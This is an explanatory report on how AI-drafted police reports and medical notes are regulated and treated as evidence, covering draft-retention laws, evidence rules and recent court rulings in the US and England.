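| First AI draft | No duty to keep it | The agency keeps it for as long as the report |
| Log | No duty to keep one | The agency keeps a log of who used the AI and which footage it drew on, for as long as the report |
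| Sanction | Possible discipline by the head of the agency for breaking its AI policy | None in the section itself |

California's required disclosure is "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The state also bars vendors from selling or sharing what an agency gives them to process, though they can use it to fix faults and improve accuracy.

The laws differ in how they treat an officer who types a few words into a chatbot and asks for a full report. Utah's definition covers any generative AI. California's starts out broadly but then applies the section to two kinds of system: those that draft narratives from camera audio or video, and those that turn an officer's dictated report into a narrative. A typed request to ChatGPT doesn't clearly fit either description. A court might read the section more broadly, but as written it covers tools that work from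 a recording more clearly than it covers typed requests, which leave the software the most to make up. California's law also doesn't apply to federal agencies.

California's requirement to keep the first draft goes well beyond Utah's law, but an earlier version of the bill was stricter. It would have required agencies to keep every draft before the final report and make those drafts readily accessible, according to the California Legislature. Police unions objected. Brian Marvel, the president of the union group PORAC, said the original bill would have burdened short-staffed departments and created broad liability. He was pleased with the narrower result, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025).

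Storage can't have been much of that burden. A 500-word draft takes up about 3 kilobytes, so 10,000 of them would fit in 30 megabytes, less than a few minutes of body-camera video. Most of the burden probably comes from finding the drafts, checking them for confidential details and handing them over in court cases, which is the problem Axon's manager had in mind.

The compromise preserves the most useful document, the first draft, but not the edit history. The law defines the first draft as the initial narrative that AI produces on its own, but an officer may generate one, find it poor, add details and generate another. If the agency keeps only the first, it may hold a draft that barely resembles the signed report. If it keeps only the second, it may be breaking the law. Keeping every AI draft would avoid this problem without requiring agencies to save officers' own edits.

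Section 13663 requires an agency to keep a log identifying the recordings behind a report for as long as it keeps the report. Other rules cover the recordings themselves, and section 13663 doesn't require the agency to keep them that long. In an old case, a lawyer could have the draft, the report and the file number of a video that no longer exists.

Under California law, an AI draft also doesn't count as the officer's statement. If the draft puts the man's hand in his pocket and the officer changes that before signing, a lawyer can't simply argue that the officer told two different stories. This seems fair, because officers should be able to correct the software without appearing to contradict themselves.

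Neither law specifies what should happen to a prosecution when the police fail to disclose AI use or lose a draft. Resch suggests that defense lawyers ask judges to exclude the evidence or to let jurors assume that whatever is missing would have hurt the prosecution, but neither law entitles them to these remedies.

### Other bills and the EU's AI Act

Under a 2026 Utah bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), an agency's failure to follow the rules would not have prevented the use of evidence made with the technology. The bill would also have made agencies publish their AI policies and list each safeguard in the software, along with whether they required it, left it off or let officers bypass it. The safeguards named in the bill match those in Draft One, including minimum editing, planted errors and limits on types of crime.

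The state senate passed the bill in February with no votes against it. The House killed it on March 6 by striking its enacting clause, the words that give a bill legal force, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). Publishing the settings would have taken little effort and shown the public whether a department had switched off the checks that Axon mentions when it defends the product, which a disclosure statement doesn't do.

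The Policing Project, a research center at New York University's law school, has written a model law for other states. Like California's, it would make agencies keep the first draft and an audit trail. It would also make them tell the prosecutor and the person under investigation that they had used AI in the case, Resch reports. Suspects would then not have to rely on noticing a line in a report that they may not receive until later.

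The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to their intended use and places the heaviest duties, including automatic logging, on those it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses in law enforcement includes evaluating the reliability of evidence and profiling suspects, but not drafting reports. A tool that only drafts narratives may therefore escape those duties, although a regulator could take a stricter view of one that also assesses what witnesses said. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, and vendors of drafting tools would have an interest in claiming that exemption. However, a prosecutor may rely mainly on a drafted statement that the software's developers consider preparatory.

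### What agencies have done about the rules

California's law led Axon to change Draft One before the law took effect. In July 2025, EFF argued that police couldn't lawfully use Draft One if the bill passed, because the product didn't keep first drafts. The governor signed the bill on October 10, and Axon scheduled a draft-retention setting for December, before the January deadline. Technical difficulty was therefore not an important reason for deleting drafts.

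Police in Fresno, one of the first California departments to use Draft One, didn't expect much trouble complying with the law. A spokesman told KVPR in October 2025 that the software already produced a disclosure statement, a signed acknowledgement and the required log. The department planned to move the disclosure from the first page to every page. It still had to work out with Axon how to store first drafts, which the law requires and which let a reader see which words the machine wrote.

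According to the defense firm Vista Criminal Law, San Diego's police department initially banned officers from using generative AI to draft reports as of March 23, 2026, partly because of SB 524. A ban is the simplest way to comply with the law because it leaves no AI drafts to label or store.

On July 31, San Diego police asked vendors for information about AI programs that help officers and investigators write reports. The department estimated that a contract would cost between $500,000 and $3 million (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). Its stated goal was to save time on reports so that officers could answer calls faster. The department specified that users must keep control over the content and structure of their reports, and it described the request as information gathering, not an invitation to bid.

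San Diego's police chief, Scott Wahl, says AI could speed up report writing, while the officers' union wants the city to pay for more staff first (Aarons, 2026, *San Diego Police Department explores AI for report writing and training*). The Manchester trial of an earlier version of Draft One found no clear time saving.

Letting officers control a report's content also doesn't make it possible to prove afterwards what they did with it. If San Diego buys a tool that drafts from body-camera audio, California law will require it to keep the first drafts. That could leave a better record than the ban did, because an officer who uses a chatbot despite a ban has reason to hide it, and the department has no log to check.

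Nobody appears to have published an audit of how many agencies in either state follow the new rules. An audit would be fairly easy in California, at least for Draft One. An inspector could pick 50 reports at random from the agency-wide list of requests and check each for the set sentence, the signature and the stored draft.

### A disclosure statement is not a provenance record

Suppose the report about the pocket carries California's disclosure on every page, but the agency has lost all other records of how the report was drafted. The man's lawyer learns that AI wrote some of the report, anywhere from one line to all of it, but can't tell whether "reached into" came from the AI or the officer. The same disclosure would appear if the officer had found the error and fixed it, so it casts equal doubt on reports whether or not officers checked them carefully.

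The sentence may also become less informative as more officers use the tools. Once nearly every report in a department carries it, readers will probably give it little attention.

An agency can have Draft One add a footer to each draft disclosing the use of AI, but the officer can remove it before submitting the report. The log will still show that the officer requested a draft, and the draft may still be in storage, but without the footer the lawyer has no particular reason to ask for either. Ferguson reports that departments in Lafayette and in Fort Collins, Colorado, had deliberately turned off the default disclosure. Elsewhere, police chiefs didn't know which reports involved AI, because officers had pasted the drafts into reports that they presented as their own writing.

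A disclosure statement mainly tells readers that software helped draft a report, while a provenance record lets them find which words it wrote. The statement made it possible to list Palm Beach County's 3,000 reports, but Draft One kept no original drafts at the time, so the list couldn't show what the software had contributed to any of them.

In the pocket case, even a complete provenance record would not show where the man's hand was, which only the video or a witness can settle. Nor would it show whether the officer checked the sentence, because an officer who compared it with the video and wrongly decided it was fine leaves the same text as one who never read it. A log with exact times could help a little. If the officer signed a 500-word narrative 20 seconds after it appeared, nobody would believe they had reviewed it carefully. But a ten-minute gap would not prove a careful review,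 since the officer may have spent most of that time on something else.

Even if the agency has kept the AI draft, often nobody will look at it, because so many cases end in guilty pleas. A defendant who can go home today by pleading guilty may not want to wait while a lawyer requests the draft.

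## How does a filed record come to count as proof?

By the time a defendant pleads guilty, police, prosecutors and judges have relied on the police report for most of the decisions in the case, often without anyone having questioned the officer who signed it.

### One false sentence in a criminal case

Suppose the officer in the pocket example searched the man's jacket and found a pistol the man had no license to carry. The officer signed a report that the man reached into the pocket, although his hand never went in. US police can pat someone down for weapons if they have specific reasons to suspect that the person is armed and dangerous, so the false detail could decide whether the search was legal. If it was illegal, a judge can keep the pistol out of the trial, and the prosecution would have little evidence left.

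| Stage | How the false sentence could matter | Can the defense question the officer? |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause statement | It gives a lawful-looking reason for the search that produced the pistol. | Usually not. A judge can decide from the written account. |
| Charge | The prosecutor sees a strong case and a man who may have gone for a gun. | No |
| Bail | The man looks dangerous to release. | Seldom. The prosecutor can usually summarize the report. |
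| Hearing on the search | It is the main justification for the search. | Usually yes |
| Plea bargaining | The man's lawyer expects to lose the argument about the search, so a poor offer looks better. | No |
| Trial | The officer may repeat it as a memory. | Yes |
| Sentence | A probation officer may copy it into the background report that the judge reads. | Seldom |

When police arrest someone without a warrant, a judge generally has to review the grounds within 48 hours. The Supreme Court held in *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) that this review doesn't require a hearing with witnesses. Apart from the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence don't apply to grand juries, warrants, preliminary hearings, bail or sentencing, and many states have similar exceptions. Courts couldn't hold a small trial after every arrest, and in theory a later trial will expose mistakes made at this stage, but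 most defendants never go to trial.

The hearing on the search is the best chance to catch the error, since the officer usually testifies and the man's lawyer can play the video. But the lawyer first has to doubt the sentence in the report, get the footage and watch it. Meanwhile the man may be in jail, with a plea offer that expires before the hearing.

The law also makes an honest mistake harder to attack than a lie. Suppose police use the same report to get a warrant for the man's apartment. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), he can challenge the warrant over a false statement only by showing that the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth, and that the warrant depended on the statement. An officer who read the draft and missed the error neither lied nor recklessly disregarded the truth. A lawyer could argue that signing an unread draft is reckless, but would need some evidence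 that the officer hadn't read it.

### Ferguson's "generative suspicion"

Ferguson makes the fullest argument about these early stages in "Generative Suspicion", a 2025 article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*. Police in the United States need reasons before they can stop, search or arrest someone, and officers usually record those reasons in the report. According to Resch, Ferguson warns that AI drafting could replace verified facts in the report with a model's predictions. The report's wording then shapes decisions about detention, motions to exclude evidence, plea bargains and trial strategy.

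In the pocket case, the officer may have searched the man on a hunch. The draft then supplies a reason the officer never had, in language that judges are used to accepting. This defeats the purpose of asking for reasons, because the legality of the search depends on what the officer knew at the time.

Ferguson also worries about influences that a reader can't see in the finished report, such as the training data and the vendor's instructions to the model. He gives the example of a tourist arrested at Yellowstone National Park for handling a bison calf. A model trained on urban crime reports might leave out facts that matter under wildlife law. This example is less convincing for today's general-purpose models, whose training text covers far more than urban crime. Some systems are also instructed to replace certain words with "more objective" ones, so the words people used may never reach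 the record. This problem is more lasting, because a better model would still follow the same instruction.

Ferguson's argument doesn't depend on human reports being good. Officers wrote in stock phrases long before AI, and a dishonest officer can invent a suspect's reach without it. But a lawyer can ask an officer who exaggerated why they chose that word, and a second officer may have described the scene differently. With AI, one company's model may draft for hundreds of departments, and the same patterns could appear in all their reports. Nobody has counted the false grounds for suspicion in AI drafts or in officers' own reports, so we don't yet know which contain more.

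### How the sentence reaches a jury

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that someone offers in court as proof that it is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, largely because the other side couldn't question the person when they made the statement. If a prosecutor offers the signed report to prove that the man reached into his pocket, the report is hearsay.

Federal courts have an exception to the hearsay rule for public records, but prosecutors can't use it in a criminal case to prove what police officers observed. Congress considered those observations less reliable than those of other officials because police and suspects are often in conflict at the scene. The jury therefore doesn't normally receive the report.

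The officer, however, can testify. If the officer can't remember the stop, the prosecutor can offer the report as a reminder. The officer reads it silently, gives it back and tells the jury that the man reached into his pocket. Legally, the evidence is now the officer's present memory, so the hearsay rule doesn't block it. The defense can inspect a report used this way on the stand and ask about it. But an officer who read the report the night before may not need it in court, and the jury may never learn that software wrote it. Spearing and colleagues found that reading false information in an AI-generated police report can impair people's memories, so the officer may sincerely believe the testimony.

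If reading the report doesn't restore the witness's memory, the prosecutor may be able to have the report read aloud as a "recorded recollection". The witness must once have known the facts, must have made or adopted the record while the facts were fresh in their memory, and must be able to vouch for its accuracy. Several federal appeals courts have allowed this with police reports when the officer testifies. An AI draft fits the word "adopted" well, and an officer who signed Axon's default statement that the report matches their recollection has already supplied much of what the prosecutor needs to meet these requirements.

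A recent change to the federal rules of evidence gives signed records more weight. Until December 2026, if a witness's testimony differed from an earlier statement, the jury could usually consider that statement only in judging the witness's credibility. It counted as proof of the facts only if the witness had made it under oath at a formal proceeding. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), which drafts changes to the rules, proposed that any earlier inconsistent statement that can be used against a witness's credibility can also count as proof, unless the judge excludes it as unfair or confusing. The Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* set December 1, 2026, as the effective date.

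Suppose the officer watches the video before trial and testifies truthfully that the man's hand stayed outside his pocket. Under the new rule, the prosecutor could offer the signed report as proof that the man reached inside. The rule can also help the defense, such as when an officer's testimony is more damaging than the report. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers supported it. The committee reasoned that the usual dangers of hearsay largely disappear when the person who made the statement is in court to answer questions. That reasoning is weaker for an AI draft, because the officer may not know where the sentence came from.

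### The right to question a witness

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally can't use an absent witness's formal accusation at trial unless the witness is unavailable and the defense has already had a chance to question them. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the Supreme Court required the laboratory analyst responsible for a report to appear for cross-examination, as *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) notes. A prosecutor therefore generally can't submit the pocket report without calling the officer to testify.

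When the officer does appear, the defense can cross-examine the officer but not the software, even if the software wrote the disputed words. According to Resch, Ferguson suggests asking which source material the officer checked, how long they spent comparing the draft with the recording, and what discrepancies they found. These questions could expose a careless review. But an officer could honestly reply, "I read it and it seemed right," which wouldn't help establish what the man's hand did.

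### What prosecutors have to disclose

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that favors the defendant and is material to guilt or punishment. Evidence is material, roughly, if there is a reasonable chance that disclosing it would have changed the result. The duty covers evidence that weakens a witness's credibility and evidence that only the police know about.

An AI draft could help the defendant a great deal if it showed that the officer added the false reach. If the software added it, the draft would mainly show that the officer missed a mistake.

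Resch argues that prosecutors may breach their ethical duties if they don't seek out and disclose the prompts, error logs and checks behind AI-generated evidence. He relies partly on an American Bar Association opinion about lawyers' use of generative AI, which he extends to AI use by police. Many prosecutors would probably dispute that extension, especially if a police department has no reason to think a report is wrong.

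Even a clear duty to disclose may not apply before a defendant pleads guilty. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors to hand over evidence about a witness's credibility before a plea. State rules can require more, but where they don't, a defendant could plead guilty without any right to learn that the officer had signed a draft containing an obviously invented detail.

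### Why medical records get in more easily

Courts are more willing to admit medical records because patients usually have good reason to tell their doctors the truth. Federal courts have a hearsay exception for what patients say about their history, symptoms and the general cause of an injury, if they say it to get a diagnosis or treatment. Another exception covers records, which can include a doctor's diagnosis, that an organization routinely makes at the time of the events they describe, using information from someone with knowledge. The other side can still object by showing that the record is untrustworthy.

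Notes written for treatment also don't usually count as accusations under the confrontation rule, so the doctor may not have to testify even in a criminal trial. At a January 2026 hearing, trial lawyer Tad Thomas told the evidence committee that courts routinely admit medical records through treating clinicians or records custodians. Nobody has to call an expert to explain the hospital's software, according to the transcript (U.S. Courts, 2026).

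An AI scribe can undermine the reasons for trusting these records. Suppose a woman tells a doctor that she fell on the stairs, but the AI scribe drafts a note in which she says someone pushed her. If the doctor signs it, the note looks like a statement by a patient with every reason to be truthful, but she never made it. It also looks like a record based on the doctor's knowledge, although the doctor heard something else. A lawyer could argue that the note is untrustworthy, but the clinic may have deleted the audio, and a custodian can testify only about how the clinic keeps its records.

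### Where a false diagnosis can go

In the UC Davis pilot, one AI draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. If the doctor had signed that draft, the error could have spread well beyond the original visit:

- **Other notes.** Clinicians can copy the diagnosis into later notes, the patient's problem list or a referral letter. A specialist may then see it in four places and take them for four confirmations, although they all come from one sentence. An ambient scribe that uses the chart as context could also put it into the next draft.
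- **Billing.** A billing coder can turn the diagnosis into a standard code for an insurance claim. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US government's health insurance for older people, the government pays insurers more for patients with certain recorded conditions, including diabetes. A false diagnosis could therefore lead to overpayment without anyone intending fraud.
- **Insurance and benefits.** A life insurer may charge more because of the diagnosis. In a disability claim, examiners compare the applicant's account with the medical records. An invented "walks without difficulty" could hurt the claim, and so could the omission of a symptom that the applicant did mention.
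- **Litigation.** If the patient later sues over nerve pain from an injury, the defendant could blame the supposed diabetes. The patient's lawyer would then have to disprove a condition that appears throughout the chart.

A blood test could disprove the diabetes diagnosis fairly easily, but no such test can show whether a patient told the doctor last March that their back was better.

US privacy rules let patients ask for corrections. A provider can refuse if it believes the record is accurate and complete, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. When a provider accepts a correction, it must make reasonable efforts to tell anyone who may rely on the old information in a way that harms the patient. Tracing every copy can still be difficult, particularly after clinicians have reworded the diagnosis in their own notes.

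### Proposed Rule 707

In US courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The evidence committee worried that someone could avoid this test by offering a machine's conclusion without an expert. For example, an officer might report a facial recognition match without knowing how the software made it. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to such evidence.

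The committee has produced two main versions. Law360 quotes the first, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) sets out the second:

| | Published for comment, August 2025 | Redraft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if it "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness" | Evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence", under the same two conditions |
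| What the side offering it must show | That it meets the four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out |
| Need for an expert | No express requirement | Ordinarily yes, with other proof allowed in "exceptional circumstances" |
| Advance notice to the other side | No express requirement | Required |
| Exemption | Output of basic scientific instruments | Facts that a judge can accept without proof |

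The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment on the rule, with the Justice Department opposed. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Thomas, for example, feared that lawyers would use it to challenge ordinary electronic medical records. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish its redraft until it had consulted technology experts. In June, the standing committee above it also took no action and sent the rule back for more study, according to the law firm Proskauer.

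The evidence committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, any version was already more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

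### Would it cover a draft that someone has signed?

Rule 707 would probably not cover the pocket report. The law professor Andrea Roth, who supports the rule, told the January hearing that it applies only to conclusions of the kind an expert would give. Anyone who watched the stop could testify that a man reached into his pocket, without being an expert. Roth's point was that this limit keeps the rule narrow, but it also leaves out most of what goes into a police narrative, such as who moved, who spoke and what they said.

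The signature creates another obstacle because once an officer adopts the draft, a prosecutor can present it as the officer's account instead of a product of AI. Usually the prosecutor won't offer the report and will just ask the officer what happened. The rule also concerns evidence at trial, so it wouldn't keep the same statement out of a bail hearing or plea negotiations.

The best argument for applying the rule comes from the explanatory note, in which the committee warns against avoiding Rule 702 by presenting AI output through an ordinary witness. An officer who remembers nothing and signs whatever the software wrote is not very different from a technician who presses a button. This argument could work where the draft contains something that calls for expertise, such as a machine translation of a suspect's Spanish or a conclusion that a particular drug caused someone's symptoms. It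 doesn't work for the hand in the pocket, which takes no expertise to describe, even if the officer contributed little to the draft.

A clinical note is a harder case because it may contain a diagnosis, which normally requires an expert. If the doctor testifies, the opposing party can question the doctor as an expert, and Rule 707 does not apply. If a records custodian presents the note instead, a court would have to decide whether to attribute the diagnosis to the doctor who signed the note or the software that wrote it. Courts would probably choose the doctor, because otherwise every AI-assisted chart could require a hearing.

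Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative on the committee, questioned whether Rule 707 would close any gap. She pointed out that if a judge thinks an ordinary witness can present the evidence, neither Rule 702 nor Rule 707 applies. Her objection was about tools such as facial recognition, but it is even stronger for narratives, because judges would nearly always think an ordinary witness can present them.

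The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes treating AI output as hearsay instead. Rule 801 defines a "statement" as an assertion by a person, which doesn't clearly cover software, and no rule squarely prevents a victim or officer from testifying that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. In the abstract of his article, which Solum (2026) reproduces in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Bellin argues that the existing hearsay exceptions could help courts separate good AI evidence from bad. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

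Bellin's approach could cover ordinary facts, which Rule 707 would miss. Under that approach, if a prosecutor offered an unsigned draft as proof of the reach, the draft would be hearsay. But a signed report is already hearsay, and an officer who testifies from a refreshed memory isn't knowingly repeating a machine's output. Neither proposal deals with a false detail that has become part of a person's own testimony.

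### How drafts could affect cases in England and Wales

Calder and colleagues asked what could go wrong at each stage of a case. Across their 15 policing tasks, they identified 17 risks and illustrated them with 42 example impacts. Seven of the risks concern the tool's output, three its inputs, two its evaluation and five the way people build and maintain it. The examples are mostly scenarios, so they show how errors could do harm but not how often they do.

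An invented detail can make a weak case look strong enough to prosecute. Suppose a witness never described the attacker, but the AI draft of the statement mentions brown hair, which the suspect has. If the witness signs it, the prosecutor may charge the suspect when the real evidence didn't justify it. The defense lawyer then sees the same statement and may advise the suspect to plead guilty.

The same detail can make a strong case fail. If other evidence clearly identifies the attacker and the witness says at trial, "I never saw her hair," the defense can use the false description to challenge the rest of the statement. Correcting the draft before the witness signs it may not solve the problem. Calder and colleagues say that police should list the earlier version among the material the prosecution doesn't plan to use. The defense could then suggest that the witness changed their story, even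 though the software made up the first version.

Some risks arise even when the facts are accurate. Officers who attend the same incident often write similar statements. A language model could make these statements nearly identical, and a defense lawyer could then suggest that the officers had colluded. A long series of drafts of a witness's statement could also make it look as if police had influenced the witness.

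Calder and colleagues cite 2025 figures showing that guilty pleas resolved 73% of cases in magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court, which hears more serious cases. After a plea, a judge or magistrate may rely on a police case summary for sentencing. An invented detail in a witness statement could enter that summary and then affect the sentence, the choice of prison and a later parole decision. Even at trial, the witness might never be questioned, because courts can accept a signed statement as evidence if the other side doesn't object. A single magistrate decides some minor cases in private, from written evidence alone.

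Judges can exclude prosecution evidence that would make the proceedings too unfair, but someone has to notice the problem and raise it. Magistrates decide both the law and the facts, so they have often already read the evidence they exclude and must disregard it when they reach a verdict.

### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Before 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the machine had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement because it was burdensome and computers had become part of everyday life.

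The Post Office Horizon scandal showed how badly the presumption could work. Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, reported missing money at local branches. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other prosecutors won more than 900 convictions against people who ran or worked in those branches. Many defendants insisted that the software was wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records the defendants needed to prove it. The High Court found in 2019 that earlier versions of Horizon had not been reliable, and Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024.

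The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence in 2025 on how criminal courts should treat evidence generated by software. Calder and colleagues cite it as a sign that courts need clearer guidance for AI. They also warn that the version of a tool used in a case may no longer exist by the time someone challenges it, or its supplier may have gone out of business. A defendant could then, like the Post Office workers, suspect an error but have no access to the records that might prove it.

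Changing the presumption would help most when software output is itself the evidence, as Horizon's accounts were. But a court treats a signed witness statement as the witness's account, so it doesn't need to presume anything about the computer. A court could require proof that the transcription or drafting software was working, but that wouldn't necessarily expose an invented detail. A language model can add "brown hair" to a statement without malfunctioning, because those words were likely to come next.

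## What have courts and prosecutors done about AI-drafted police records?

Prosecutors objected to AI drafts before judges did. Prosecutors use police reports to decide what to charge, and at trial they have to call the officer who signed the report to testify before a jury.

### King County refuses AI-assisted reports

In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which covers Seattle, told local police that it would not accept any narrative produced with help from AI. Some agencies had asked whether they could use Draft One or ChatGPT. Daniel Clark, a chief deputy, answered them in a memo that GeekWire obtained through a public records request.

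Clark worried about errors like one in an "otherwise excellent" report, which mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene. He didn't explain how the officer got into the report, but a name spoken over the police radio could have been enough. He wrote that someone reviewing a lot of material on deadline could easily miss an error like this. The officer who signed the report could then tell a jury that it is accurate, and blame the AI when the defense proves that it isn't.

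Draft One kept no drafts in 2024, so the officer could not prove that the software had made the mistake. Officers certify these reports under penalty of perjury, and prosecutors must tell the defense about evidence that a police witness has been dishonest. An honest officer could therefore get a reputation for lying that defense lawyers raise in later cases. Clark was also trying to protect the police, whereas critics of deleted drafts usually worry about defendants.

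He also objected to Draft One because the software alone determined which parts of the audio were unintelligible, and it didn't track how many errors officers had fixed. He objected to ChatGPT mainly over confidentiality, because federal rules restrict where police can send criminal justice information.

Axon replied that Draft One works strictly from the audio transcript, that the company had set the model to minimize speculation, and that an officer must edit, review and approve every report. The reply doesn't really answer Clark, who expected officers to miss some small errors in that review, and it doesn't address the missing drafts.

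The refusal was still in force in April 2025, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*. A spokesperson for the prosecutors said they needed "every report to be written by a human" so that cases would hold up in court. One of Clark's reasons is weaker now that agencies can have Draft One save its original drafts. Clark had also written that he hoped such reports would become reliable soon, so the office may have reconsidered.

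Even at its strictest, the policy didn't cover everything police write. Seattle's police watchdog investigated an allegation that a sworn employee had used AI to draft emails and "Blue Team" reports, which are connected with use-of-force reporting. It concluded that the prosecutors' refusal didn't apply because this wasn't a criminal case. The police department's own computer policy had no guidance on AI. The watchdog recommended that the department write an AI policy and require employees to disclose AI use in reports.

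The refusal also depends on officers admitting they used AI. In the experiment by Adams and his team, supervisors with decades of experience couldn't identify the AI-assisted reports, and there's no reason to think prosecutors would do better.

Other prosecutors have issued warnings without refusing the reports, leaving the decision to each department. Fair and Just Prosecution, a group that works with reform-minded prosecutors, warned in *New FJP Issue Brief Warns of Risks with AI-Generated Police Reports* (2025) that the tools threaten accuracy, due process and public trust. In September 2026, the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, urged police to "be cautious", Jones reported.

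### A drunk-driving arrest in Phoenix

The most prominent court ruling so far came from Maricopa County, Arizona, in November 2026. A state trooper had arrested Anthony Quidera, 37, on Interstate 10 in Phoenix shortly after midnight on October 29. According to the trooper's report, Quidera was driving at about 100 miles per hour, his breath smelled of alcohol, and there were several open containers in the car. The trooper also reported "six out of six" cues of intoxication in field sobriety tests, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

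The trooper's probable cause statement ended with a disclosure that the report "was generated with assistance from Truleo AI". The disclosure also stated that the content reflected the officer's own observations and recollections, and that "all facts and statements are based solely on the officer's account," according to Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*.

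At Quidera's first hearing, Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the county's Superior Court, said he couldn't meaningfully weigh whether a generative AI had written the factual allegations, in whole or in part. "Therefore, the court is unable to determine probable cause at this time," he said, and ordered Quidera's release.

Henderson reports that Fenzel's written order even listed the "signature of affiant officer", meaning the officer who vouches for the statement, among the things that AI might have written. If a judge can't tell whether the officer personally signed, the assurance at the end of the report gives little reason to trust it. It could be a standard footer that software adds to every report, which would show nothing about what this trooper remembered or checked.

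Nobody showed that any detail in the report was false, and Fenzel didn't find that one was. But he might want to know where the details came from because Truleo's Field Notes, like Draft One, drafts from body-camera audio, which doesn't record the smell of alcohol. The six cues probably come from a test in which the officer watches for three signs in each eye, and audio doesn't record those either. If the trooper used a tool of this kind, these details could be in the report only because the trooper said them aloud, added them separately or edited them in, or because the model supplied them. Many drunk-driving reports contain results like "six out of six", so a model could plausibly fill it in, but a trooper who had just seen six cues would write the same thing.

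### A release, not a dismissal

Fenzel said that his order didn't stop the case from going forward, according to ABC News, but some news reports described the ruling as the end of the case. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Judge Tosses DUI Case After Trooper's AI-Written Report* (2026) reported that Fenzel had dismissed the case, but also said that Quidera still faced charges of drunk driving, speeding and having an open container.

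The difference comes from the type of hearing. At an initial appearance, a judge or commissioner decides whether there is probable cause, informs the person of the charges and their rights, sets the conditions of release and picks the next court date. *Initial Appearances and Arraignments* (Adornetto, 2023), a set of training slides for the county's justice courts, lists these tasks. Nobody decides guilt at this stage. If the judge or commissioner finds that the paperwork doesn't show probable cause, there are no longer grounds for holding the person, but prosecutors can return with better evidence, such as the video, a blood test or a statement in the trooper's own words.

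Quidera was due back in court on November 12 and didn't appear. That is a downside of the release, although people also miss hearings after judges release them on ordinary paperwork.

The ruling also doesn't bind other judges, because a commissioner made it at a first hearing. Another commissioner could accept a report with the same disclosure.

### The knife in Gilbert

Two weeks after Quidera's arrest, Fenzel considered another AI-assisted report. Police in Gilbert, a suburb of Phoenix, had arrested a 28-year-old woman on November 12 after a call about a domestic disturbance. Her relatives alleged that she had damaged property and held a knife in front of someone's face, and that they had then retreated to a locked room. Police booked her for felony aggravated assault, misdemeanor disorderly conduct and misdemeanor criminal damage. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office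 Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) describes the case and quotes the court order.

The officer had used Draft One, which Gilbert police adopted in fall 2025. The report included a note at the bottom that the officer had used the tool, had reviewed and edited the report, and believed it accurately reflected their recollection.

Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony, mainly because he saw too little information in the narrative about whether the alleged victim reasonably feared an immediate injury. According to the narrative, the woman had made no specific threats and hadn't moved toward the alleged victim. A different judge might have thought a knife in front of someone's face was enough, but that disagreement would be about assault, not about AI.

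He found probable cause for both misdemeanors but wrote that "the weight of evidence is limited" because there was little information about how much generative AI had contributed to the narrative.

As in Quidera's case, nobody showed that the software had invented anything. If anything, the AI-assisted narrative helped the woman. Reports often leave out what didn't happen, but this one recorded that she made no specific threats and didn't step forward. Either Draft One took this from the audio or the officer added it, and the note at the bottom doesn't show which. An invented threat there could have preserved the felony charge.

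It isn't clear why Fenzel accepted part of the Gilbert report after rejecting all of Quidera's. One possible reason is that the Gilbert officer personally claimed to have reviewed and edited the draft, while the Truleo disclosure referred to "the officer" in the third person and didn't mention any review. Fenzel may also have decided that his first ruling went too far.

### Were the rulings right?

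The best argument for Fenzel is that the state has to justify holding someone. At a first hearing, the officer's written account is usually all the judge has, and it's only as reliable as the officer's knowledge. If the judge can't tell how much of it comes from the officer, it's reasonable for that uncertainty to count against the state, particularly since the state chose the software. The trooper could also have easily fixed the problem by adding a few sworn sentences about the stop without using AI.

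Sean Harrington, who directs an AI and legal technology lab at Arizona State University, wasn't convinced. He told the Phoenix Focal that no rule stops officers from drafting these statements with AI, and that they remain answerable for every fact in them. In his view, Arizona has generally evaluated whether the facts are reliable, without blanket bans on the technology.

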